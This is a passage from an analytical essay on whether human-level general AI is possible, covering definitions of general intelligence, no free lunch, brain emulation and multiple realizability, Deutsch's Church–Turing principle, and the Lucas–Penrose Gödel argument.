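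LeCun gives a better argument in the same interview. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to others nearby. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Nobody has tried this, but artificial networks do behave this way. A network that connects every input to every unit learns scrambled pictures as well as ordinary ones. A network with local connections does better than that on ordinary pictures but worse on scrambled ones, and the visual cortex seems to have the same trade-off.

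### General or universal

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis considers an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counts both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, though he grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

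LeCun agreed that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a Turing machine can, but said the person would be extremely inefficient at most problems. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise say that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

LeCun's argument is stronger. The processor in a washing machine would also be universal in Turing's sense if it had enough memory, so universality can't be what makes people unusually general. Learning a function from examples is also harder than computing it from instructions. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no single program can learn every computable function this way, however many examples it gets. So no computer is literally "capable of learning anything computable", and neither is a brain if a computer could simulate it.

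Hassabis argues more convincingly from what people have done. He points out that they invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues describe humans as adaptable within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but a range that includes designing airliners is hard to describe as narrow. Human ability extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it, so it is reasonable to call it general, even if it falls far short of universal.

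### No free lunch

Both sides appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. It concerns methods that search for good solutions by testing one point after another. For any two such methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never test the same point twice,

Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_*f* P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

Here *m* is the number of points tested, *d* is the list of values found, and the sum covers every possible function *f* from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. In words, no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems.

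A similar result holds for learning from examples. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen whether the lamp is on for three of the four settings. Of the 16 possible rules, two fit what the learner has seen, and they disagree about the fourth setting. If all the rules are equally likely, even the best learner will predict the fourth setting correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss.

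The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. In the real world they aren't, because objects persist, nearby points tend to look alike, and the laws of physics stay the same from day to day. A learner that assumes such regularities will do well at an enormous range of real tasks and badly at patternless ones of no practical interest. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but it doesn't limit how many real tasks one system can do well, and brains already do a great many.

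Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Learning to read helps both nurses and lawyers, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, and they are probably right that a specialist would do either job better. But advanced AI only has to match people, who are very bad at predicting how proteins fold, rather than specialist systems.

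The definition by Morris and colleagues requires human-level performance or better across a wide range of tasks. The claim that this is unachievable with finite resources goes too far. Ten thousand people with different occupations can do a very wide range of tasks at a human level, and their brains use about 200 kilowatts in total, or 20 watts each.

### Generality across which tasks?

If treating all tasks equally makes every learner equal, a measure of general ability has to give some tasks more weight than others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this in 2007 without using human tasks at all. Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

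Υ(*π*) = Σ_{*μ*∈*E*} 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*E* is the set of all computable environments, and *V* is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, of agent *π* in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count for much more than complex ones, since an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

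Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other would get about 0.116 overall. An agent that scored 0.5 and 1.0 respectively would get about 0.094, even though its unweighted average is higher.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly because no program can compute *K*. If one could, a second, short program could use it to go through all strings of symbols in order and print the first one that no program shorter than a billion bits can produce. But the second program would itself be much shorter than a billion bits, so printing that string would be a contradiction. Researchers can look for short programs, but they generally can't be sure that no shorter one exists. The weights also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can change which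 of two agents scores higher.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg–Hutter definition because no finite system could perform well in all computable environments. This objection seems mistaken to me, because the formula gives every agent a score and has no pass mark.

 A measure can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of its scale.

Any other set of weights is also a choice. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. Generality is then the system's average score:

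*G*_*μ*(*A*; *B*) = E_{*τ*∼*μ*}[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*)]

*A* is the system, *B* is the budget, Π is the system's score on task *τ*, and *μ* is the distribution of tasks (here, not an environment), which determines how often each task comes up. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at writing letters and 0.2 at arithmetic, while another scores 0.5 at letters and 1.0 at arithmetic. If 90% of the work is letters and the rest is arithmetic, the first system averages 0.83 and the second 0.55. If the proportions are reversed, the averages are 0.27 and 0.95.

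Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. This can happen only to a system near the pass mark. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the tasks are swapped for others, the average can fall by at most 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the pass mark could lose its status. Slightly rewording every task could lower the average further, because a system might handle one wording and fail on another. Another of Majumdar's results is that no program can reliably determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Programmers can prove that particular programs sort lists correctly, even though no program can determine this for every program.

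Majumdar dismisses "human-level intelligence" as a sociological comparison, partly because the phrase does not specify which humans or which tasks. Aguilera Briones makes the same complaint about such phrases. Once someone specifies both, the argument from the brain still applies. If people can do the chosen tasks within the chosen budget, physics permits a system that can do them too.

### Learning instead of doing

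Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions: whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them, and which tasks count. Some of the main definitions fit into their scheme roughly as follows:

| Which tasks | Able to do them | Able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Hassabis's reply to LeCun |
| Anything important | | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
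| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
| Important things humans can do | OpenAI's charter | Nilsson's employment test |

No single person can do every human job, but a healthy baby could grow up to speak any human language and train for any of a huge number of occupations. In the argument from the brain, a single brain is therefore much better evidence that physics permits a general learner than that it permits a system that can already do everything.

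François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised. If one player reaches a given standard at chess after 50 games and another needs five million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided they started with the same knowledge. Chollet worries that developers can make a system skilled just by giving it enough training data. He still uses people as the benchmark, but describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

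A machine could do every human task and still score badly on Chollet's measure if it needed a million times as much practice as a person to learn them. It would still count as advanced AI, because the term refers to what a system can do. Brains show that efficient learning is also physically possible, though evolution supplied some of the knowledge they start with.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Learning speed is sensible to measure, but someone still has to choose the tasks, because a system may learn languages quickly and juggling slowly. They also leave open what makes a task useful. Their goal is harder to reach than AGI as most people define it, since it requires beating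 humans at everything they do. The proposal gives no reason to think that matching humans is impossible.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) starts from a similar view of human intelligence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the term "general intelligence". It argues that if human intelligence is mostly a collection of narrow skills, then millions of specialist programs, for eye disease, supply chains and so on, would together count as general intelligence. This is right by a task-based definition, as long as the programs cover nearly everything people do. They would also need to handle jobs that fall between two specialists or that nobody has seen before, as people routinely do.

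### A general factor in AI test scores

In psychology, "general intelligence" has an older meaning that doesn't depend on how many tasks someone can do. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in human test scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person taking tests. Among 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Some of this was because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found 66%, but they attributed this more to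 accumulated knowledge than to reasoning ability.

The factor seems to weaken in newer models. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that the later group, with just four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. Several of the tests had also become too easy. When every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and correlations between tests shrink even if the models are no more specialised than before.

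Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most pairs of tests are negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and infers that the factor masks specialised abilities. But the method itself produces most of this negative correlation. All five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one test has to be offset by low scores on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

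Even a strong general factor would be poor evidence of whether a system can do what people do. Models that could only answer written questions might have one, because the better models would answer more questions of every kind, but they still couldn't do most jobs. If every model could do every human task perfectly, their scores would all be the same and there would be no general factor.

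## The argument from the brain, premise by premise

Once someone has chosen which human tasks count, the argument from the brain goes like this:

1. Human beings can do these tasks.
2. They do them through physical processes, chiefly in the brain.
3. How well a system does a cognitive task depends on how its processes turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, not on its material.
4. People could make an artefact whose processes do this in the same way.

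The weak conclusion follows: some artefact could match human cognitive abilities. The strong conclusion, that a digital computer running a suitable program could match them, needs one more premise:

5. A digital computer could imitate those processes closely enough to do the tasks equally well.

The evidence that human abilities depend on physical processes is that physical changes to the brain change what a person can do. For example, a stroke on the left side can take away a person's speech but leave their understanding of speech nearly intact. Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, can reply that the brain may be like a radio, which stops playing music when it is smashed although the orchestra is somewhere else. But engineers can trace a radio's signal to its aerial, and nobody has found anything like an aerial in the brain. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) is sympathetic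 to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that no artefact could reproduce. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise that people could make such an artefact is almost the same as the weak conclusion, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for believing that premise.

### An assembled duplicate

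Suppose engineers recorded how the molecules in a tax accountant's brain and body fit together, then assembled the same structure from new molecules. If the accountant's abilities come from physical processes, the duplicate would have the same abilities, because a physical system's behavior depends on its present state and its surroundings, not on how it was made. The duplicate never went to school, but school affects the accountant's work today only through the changes it left in the brain, and the duplicate's brain has those changes too.

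The duplicate could be imperfect and still do the accountant's work. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, but the ability to fill in a tax return does not depend on one exact state. The accountant's own molecules are always moving, and the accountant keeps that ability as their quantum state changes.

The duplicate contains the same materials as the original, so the argument supports the weak conclusion without assuming that material is irrelevant. Even people who believe that only living tissue can think have no reason to reject it. A molecular copy would also meet the condition set by John Searle, who holds, according to SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, that brains cause minds and that anything else that causes a mind must duplicate the brain's specific causal powers.

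A critic could fairly answer that the engineers have only made another accountant, by a very expensive method. One accountant also cannot do nearly all human tasks, but several thousand duplicates of people in different jobs, linked by telephone, could. The thought experiment rules out the view that a thing has to grow naturally to have human abilities, but it does not show how far an engineer could depart from biology.

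### Changing the material

Philosophers call something multiply realisable if physically different things can play the same role. A wooden board with a spring and a plastic box with a door can both be mousetraps because they both catch mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits Hilary Putnam with bringing the idea into the philosophy of mind. In 1967 Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. He pointed out that people, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although a single physical-chemical state is unlikely to occur in all of them exactly when they are in pain. The same reasoning applies to imagined cases, such as silicon androids and Martians made of green slime.

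This became an early argument for functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects determine what kind of state it is. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature cry out and nurse the wound, regardless of the mechanism.

Putnam's examples of real animals are weaker evidence for thinking machines than they seem, because octopuses have neurons too. The philosopher John Bickle emphasises that neuroscientists routinely assume that mechanisms carry over from one species to another, and that their methods depend on this. David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 3 one week and 61 another. His reply may rescue the theory that Putnam attacked, but it does not weaken the argument from the brain, which requires only that different materials can do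 the same work.

The argument also doesn't need a theory of pain, because advanced AI is defined by what it can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* says that memory is probably multiply realisable and that water is not. Only H₂O is water, but a notebook, a hard drive and a brain can all store a telephone number. Cognitive tasks are like memory in this respect, since a correct translation of a contract is correct whether a person or a machine produced it.

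A few replacement parts for the nervous system already exist. In a healthy ear, hair cells convert sound into signals in the auditory nerve. A cochlear implant stimulates the nerve with electrodes instead, and many deaf people who have one can follow speech. If a device replaced a single neuron in the brain and gave its neighbours all the same signals at the same times, the neighbours would carry on as before, and so would the person. An engineer could then replace the next neuron, and eventually all 86 billion.

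Sending "all the same signals" is the difficult part, because neurons release many chemicals, respond to hormones, and form and lose connections as a person learns. A device that only fired at the right moments might leave out something that matters. An essay in The New Atlantis raises the question of which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation of the mind could leave out. The question is easy to answer for a computer, because its designers made the program independent of the exact voltages in the chips, but nothing required evolution to separate the brain into layers like this. This is a good reason to expect replacement to be hard, and perhaps to require a lot of chemical detail. It would refute the premise about material only if some necessary effect could be produced only by a living cell, and nobody has identified such an effect.

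### Birds and aeroplanes

Some critics of the argument from the brain object that an existence proof in one medium proves nothing about another. A burning candle is no evidence that glass can burn, and in their view intelligent brains are likewise no evidence for intelligent computers.

People who defend the argument usually bring up birds. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that birds, bats and insects demonstrated heavier-than-air flight before people mastered it. These animals disproved the idea that only things lighter than air could fly, but they did not show that a rigid metal wing with a propeller would work. Engineers needed an understanding of lift, experiments with gliders, and a light enough engine to show that. Likewise, the existence of brains disproves the claim that no physical system could have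 human abilities, but critics are right that it takes further premises to conclude that a digital computer could have them.

The comparison with flight makes advanced AI look easier than it may be, for two reasons. First, lift is measurable and the same equations describe it for a bird's wing and an aeroplane's, but no theory of intelligence covers brains and computers in comparable detail. Second, aeroplanes do only part of what birds do. An airliner carries far more weight than a bird, but it cannot land on a branch or find its own fuel. If "artificial flight" had meant doing nearly everything that birds do in the air, the Wright brothers would not have achieved it in 1903.

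In another respect, though, cognitive tasks should be easier than flight to reproduce in a different material. An aeroplane has to hold up its own weight, so its material matters a good deal. A cognitive task produces a signal, such as a sentence or a diagnosis, and ink, sound or electric current can carry the same signal. The material still affects a machine's speed and power use, so the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts does not show that a computer could do the same work on 20 watts.

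### Deutsch's principle

The strong conclusion needs a reason to think that computers, in particular, could imitate what brains do. The most ambitious reason is David Deutsch's physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed that a universal computer operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system".

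A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes it statistically indistinguishable from that system in every possible experiment, once the experimenter has matched up their inputs and outputs. A computer operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the movement depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the rule for the movement in full. The principle covers any system on which people could do an experiment. If a brain is such a system and the principle is true, some program would make a computer respond to questions just as that brain would.

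Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle in this strict form. In classical physics, a pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range. There are more such angles than finite inputs to a Turing machine, so most angles have no input that represents them exactly. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which stores and processes quantum states directly, and asserted that it could satisfy the principle. A Turing machine can still compute every function on the whole numbers that this quantum computer can.

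An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one, but *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that the time required grows exponentially. A full description of 50 two-state particles takes about 10^15 numbers, and each extra particle doubles the total. The principle therefore concerns only what is computable, not whether the computation can be done in a practical amount of time.

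Most people who rely on the principle today use a weaker version that requires only approximate simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Church–Turing thesis gives one, which it calls the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. The entry describes whether this is true as an open question. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying the standard three-dimensional wave equation can start from a computable state and later behave in a way that violates the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. Nobody knows whether such a starting state could occur in nature.

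Deutsch argued that the principle is an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that all of them fail to simulate some system. But physicists would have to give it up if a theory that contradicted it passed experimental tests. Such a theory might predict a device that determines in a fixed time whether any given program will ever stop. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) argues that every physical theory has its own version of the thesis, which may be true for one theory and false for another.

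In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch went further and wrote that AGI must be possible because the universality of computation "follows from the known laws of physics". His 1985 paper supports a more cautious claim, that the principle is consistent with what physicists know about interactions in nature. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks it should be possible to deduce from the laws of physics a version of the principle that allows approximation. Until someone does, the principle remains a conjecture, as Landgrebe and Smith also stress.

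The argument from the brain needs much less than the full principle. It requires only that a computer could approximate a brain well enough to do the brain's job, not that it could also simulate a black hole. Brains are also noisy. A synapse often fails to pass on a pulse, so abilities that survive such failures are unlikely to depend on extremely precise physical values.

Small errors can still grow. In a simulation of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from the end of another rod, even a tiny error in the starting angles soon makes the motion diverge from that of the real pendulum, though the simulation still swings like a double pendulum. Similarly, a simulated accountant might word a letter to a client differently from the original accountant, but the letter would only have to be as good. A computer could match a person's abilities, as the strong conclusion requires, without predicting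 what any particular person will do.

### Whether the brain is literally a computer

Searle's 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a digital computer could simulate the brain's operations. The address is mainly about the first. Searle answered no to the second and yes to the third, but for the third he cited the Church–Turing thesis, which does not support his answer.

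One of Searle's arguments is that almost anything counts as a computer under a loose enough description. This is the problem of the rock warming in the sun, and the same reply applies. The philosopher John Preston distinguishes this argument from one that Searle thought more fundamental. In that argument, a computer manipulates symbols, but a voltage is a symbol only because someone treats it as one. Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". On this view, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way that people discovered that the heart is a pump.

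If he is right, a pocket calculator is a computer only from its users' point of view, but it still gives them correct totals. A machine that did an accountant's job would do it equally well whether or not its symbols would still be symbols without people to read them.

Searle also made fun of the comparison by listing its predecessors. When he was a child, people assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic systems, and Leibniz to a mill. Deutsch replied in his 2012 essay that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, and he has a point. A computer can simulate a switchboard or a mill, while a switchboard cannot imitate a mill. This is a reason to expect that a computer could simulate a brain, but not to think that the brain is a computer.

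Other participants disagree mainly about what the word "computer" should mean. Gualtiero Piccinini, writing with Sonya Bahar in 2013, argued that the brain does compute, but in a way that is neither digital nor analog. Each pulse from a neuron is all or nothing, like a digit, but the rate and timing of the pulses vary continuously. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Brains as Computers* (2022), objected that a computer is a programmable machine and that nobody programs a brain. He considered it a metaphor to say that evolution or learning "programs" it. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap replied the same year, in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless*, that the word has two definitions. In computer science, it means any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and Richards and Lillicrap count the brain as one. In everyday use, it means a human-made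 device that works through its inputs in sequence, which a brain plainly is not.

Richards and Lillicrap seem right that much of this is a dispute about words. If the brain isn't a computer in any interesting sense, the case of the assembled duplicate is unaffected, since the duplicate wouldn't be one either. The premise that a computer could imitate the brain's processes closely enough is also unaffected, since it is about imitation. But engineers would lose a shortcut. If the brain ran something like a program, they might be able to find that program and run it on other hardware, ignoring the cells. Otherwise, a faithful imitation might have to follow the physics of the cells in much more detail, which would require correspondingly more computation.

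### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers uses these ideas to make an argument about the future. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
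3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Without these qualifications about the future, the argument's conclusion is that AI is physically possible.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system with "law-governed parts interacting in a law-governed way". Such a machine does not need a designer or a program. The heart and the liver qualify, and Chalmers sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. Many people who deny that the brain is a computer could accept that it is this kind of machine.

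The argument depends most on the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers supports it by claiming that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and that simulating the microphysics of any machine closely enough will emulate it. The first claim is similar to the approximate version of Deutsch's principle, so the argument depends on that conjecture, at least for brains. He also appeals to the steady progress of biology. The premise that emulation will result in AI follows almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He uses this stipulation to set aside Searle's objection that a system could behave intelligently without having a mind.

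Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that it follows symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that an artificial system wouldn't have to follow rules or be a computer, either. If the brain exploits some exotic physical process, engineers could build a device that does too. This is a good reply, but it supports only the weak conclusion, that some artificial system could match the brain. If Penrose were right, the strong conclusion, that a computer could do so, would fail, because Chalmers's case for emulation assumes that a computer can simulate the brain's microphysics as closely as anyone likes.

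In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries. Several critics said that intelligence depends on a body or a culture, not just on processing information. He replied that engineers could give the system a robot body and intelligent company, or simulate its surroundings as well as its brain, though that would take more resources. Igor Aleksander thought that people would first need to understand their own psychology completely. Chalmers answered that brute-force emulation could work without much theory of how the mind works. He answered the objection that the brain might be too complex with a timetable: about a century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and environment. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants" estimates.

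### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also gives an argument that does not involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to make clear what an opponent would have to deny. Someone could still reject the argument by holding that evolution needed supernatural help, enormous luck, or a history too complex to reproduce.

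Evolution may also have needed luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence could evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We would therefore find at least one intelligent species on our planet however rare such planets were. This is a selection effect, like interviewing only lottery winners, which would show that it is possible to win but not how likely it is.

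One brain is enough to show that physics permits human abilities, even if its existence took extraordinary luck, so the argument from the brain survives the selection effect. The selection effect does weaken the inference that engineers should find those abilities easy to reproduce.

How much it weakens that inference depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

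According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you would certainly be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the probability of being in one of them would be only one in a hundred. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

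The self-sampling assumption barely changes the relative probability that intelligence evolves easily or with difficulty, because all evolved observers live on a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by about 10^1000 to 1, because easy evolution would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Even evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to 1 would hardly matter. Many people find this suspicious, and they probably should. The same reasoning implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist.

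Under the self-sampling assumption, abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because observers did not have to find them outside their own ancestry. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows' ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning, memory and tool use therefore do not seem to take extraordinary luck to evolve once there are animals with simple nervous systems.

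This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems were already present in the common ancestor, so they may have been hard to evolve. As far as anyone knows, the steps from a crow's abilities to a person's have happened only once, and whatever makes crows clever might not extend to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and should make people somewhat more confident that they can build it. But the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

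Repeating evolution on a computer would also take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10^25 neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations a second), though their own figures for the computation per neuron imply a low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence and skipping things like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Chalmers accepted that the doubts about luck and complexity were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument from emulation.

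## The view that human thought is not computable

The strong conclusion is false if brains do something that no program can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that brains do. Their evidence is that people can understand a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements, such that a program could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

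Gödel gave every statement and proof in the system a number, much as a computer stores a text file as one long string of digits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "statement number *n* has no proof in *F*" becomes a claim about whole numbers. He constructed a statement *G*, now called the Gödel sentence of *F*, that makes this claim about its own number. An English sentence can refer to itself in a similar way: "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation.

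Suppose *F* proved *G*. The proof would have a number, and *F* could do the calculation that checks it, so *F* would also prove that *G* has a proof in *F*. But that is the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, *G* has no proof in *F*, which is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

This reasoning is simple enough to formalize in *F*, so *F* can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which we have seen it cannot. This gives Gödel's second theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

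### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine could be a complete model of a mind.

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms. Any arithmetic that the machine produces as true is then a theorem of the resulting formal system.
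3. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce its Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.

Lucas accepted that machines might be much better than people at most of mathematics, so an AI system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove is not a counterexample to his view.

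An engineer could respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but this makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even if the engineer programmed the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, it would be generating them by a finite rule, and Gödel's method would produce another sentence that the rule never reaches. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he only has to outdo the one machine that his opponent says is equivalent to him. That is fair, but it means he has not found any statement that people can recognise as true and computers in general cannot, because for any Gödel sentence, some other computer can produce it.

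People have a similar limitation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts C. H. Whiteley's 1962 reply, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". The sentence is true because Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it. Everybody else can say that it is true, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

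### Whether people know that they are consistent

The most doubtful step is the claim that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel showed only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove that much too. The person gets further only by knowing that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are sure of this for the usual axioms of arithmetic, which fit on a page, but nobody could be sure of it after reading a billion lines of code that described a brain.

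Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that each of us may be a machine too complicated for us to work out its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him work it out. But if he is a machine, that machine could get the same help, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine from learning from outside what it could not prove alone.

Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then not apply, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they take something back rather than go on to assert whatever they like. This describes the contradictions people notice well, but others may stay hidden. Lucas himself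 mentions the common-sense theory of sets, which seemed obviously right until logicians derived a contradiction from it.

He also thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency without a formal proof, since they have to assume it to think at all. They may have to assume it, but a necessary assumption can still be false. An engineer could also build a machine that relied on its own consistency in practice without proving it.

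Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for advanced AI would be small. His argument would show only that a given machine cannot establish its own Gödel sentence, which he calls a "rather niggling" matter. Accountants and radiologists do nothing like this in their work. A computer that couldn't do it could still do nearly everything people do, unless people also use the same non-computable ability in ordinary thinking.

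Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody can ever solve. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Penrose's stronger argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose first claims that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Few of his critics dispute this. Chalmers accepts it, but says that mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm too complicated for them to check.

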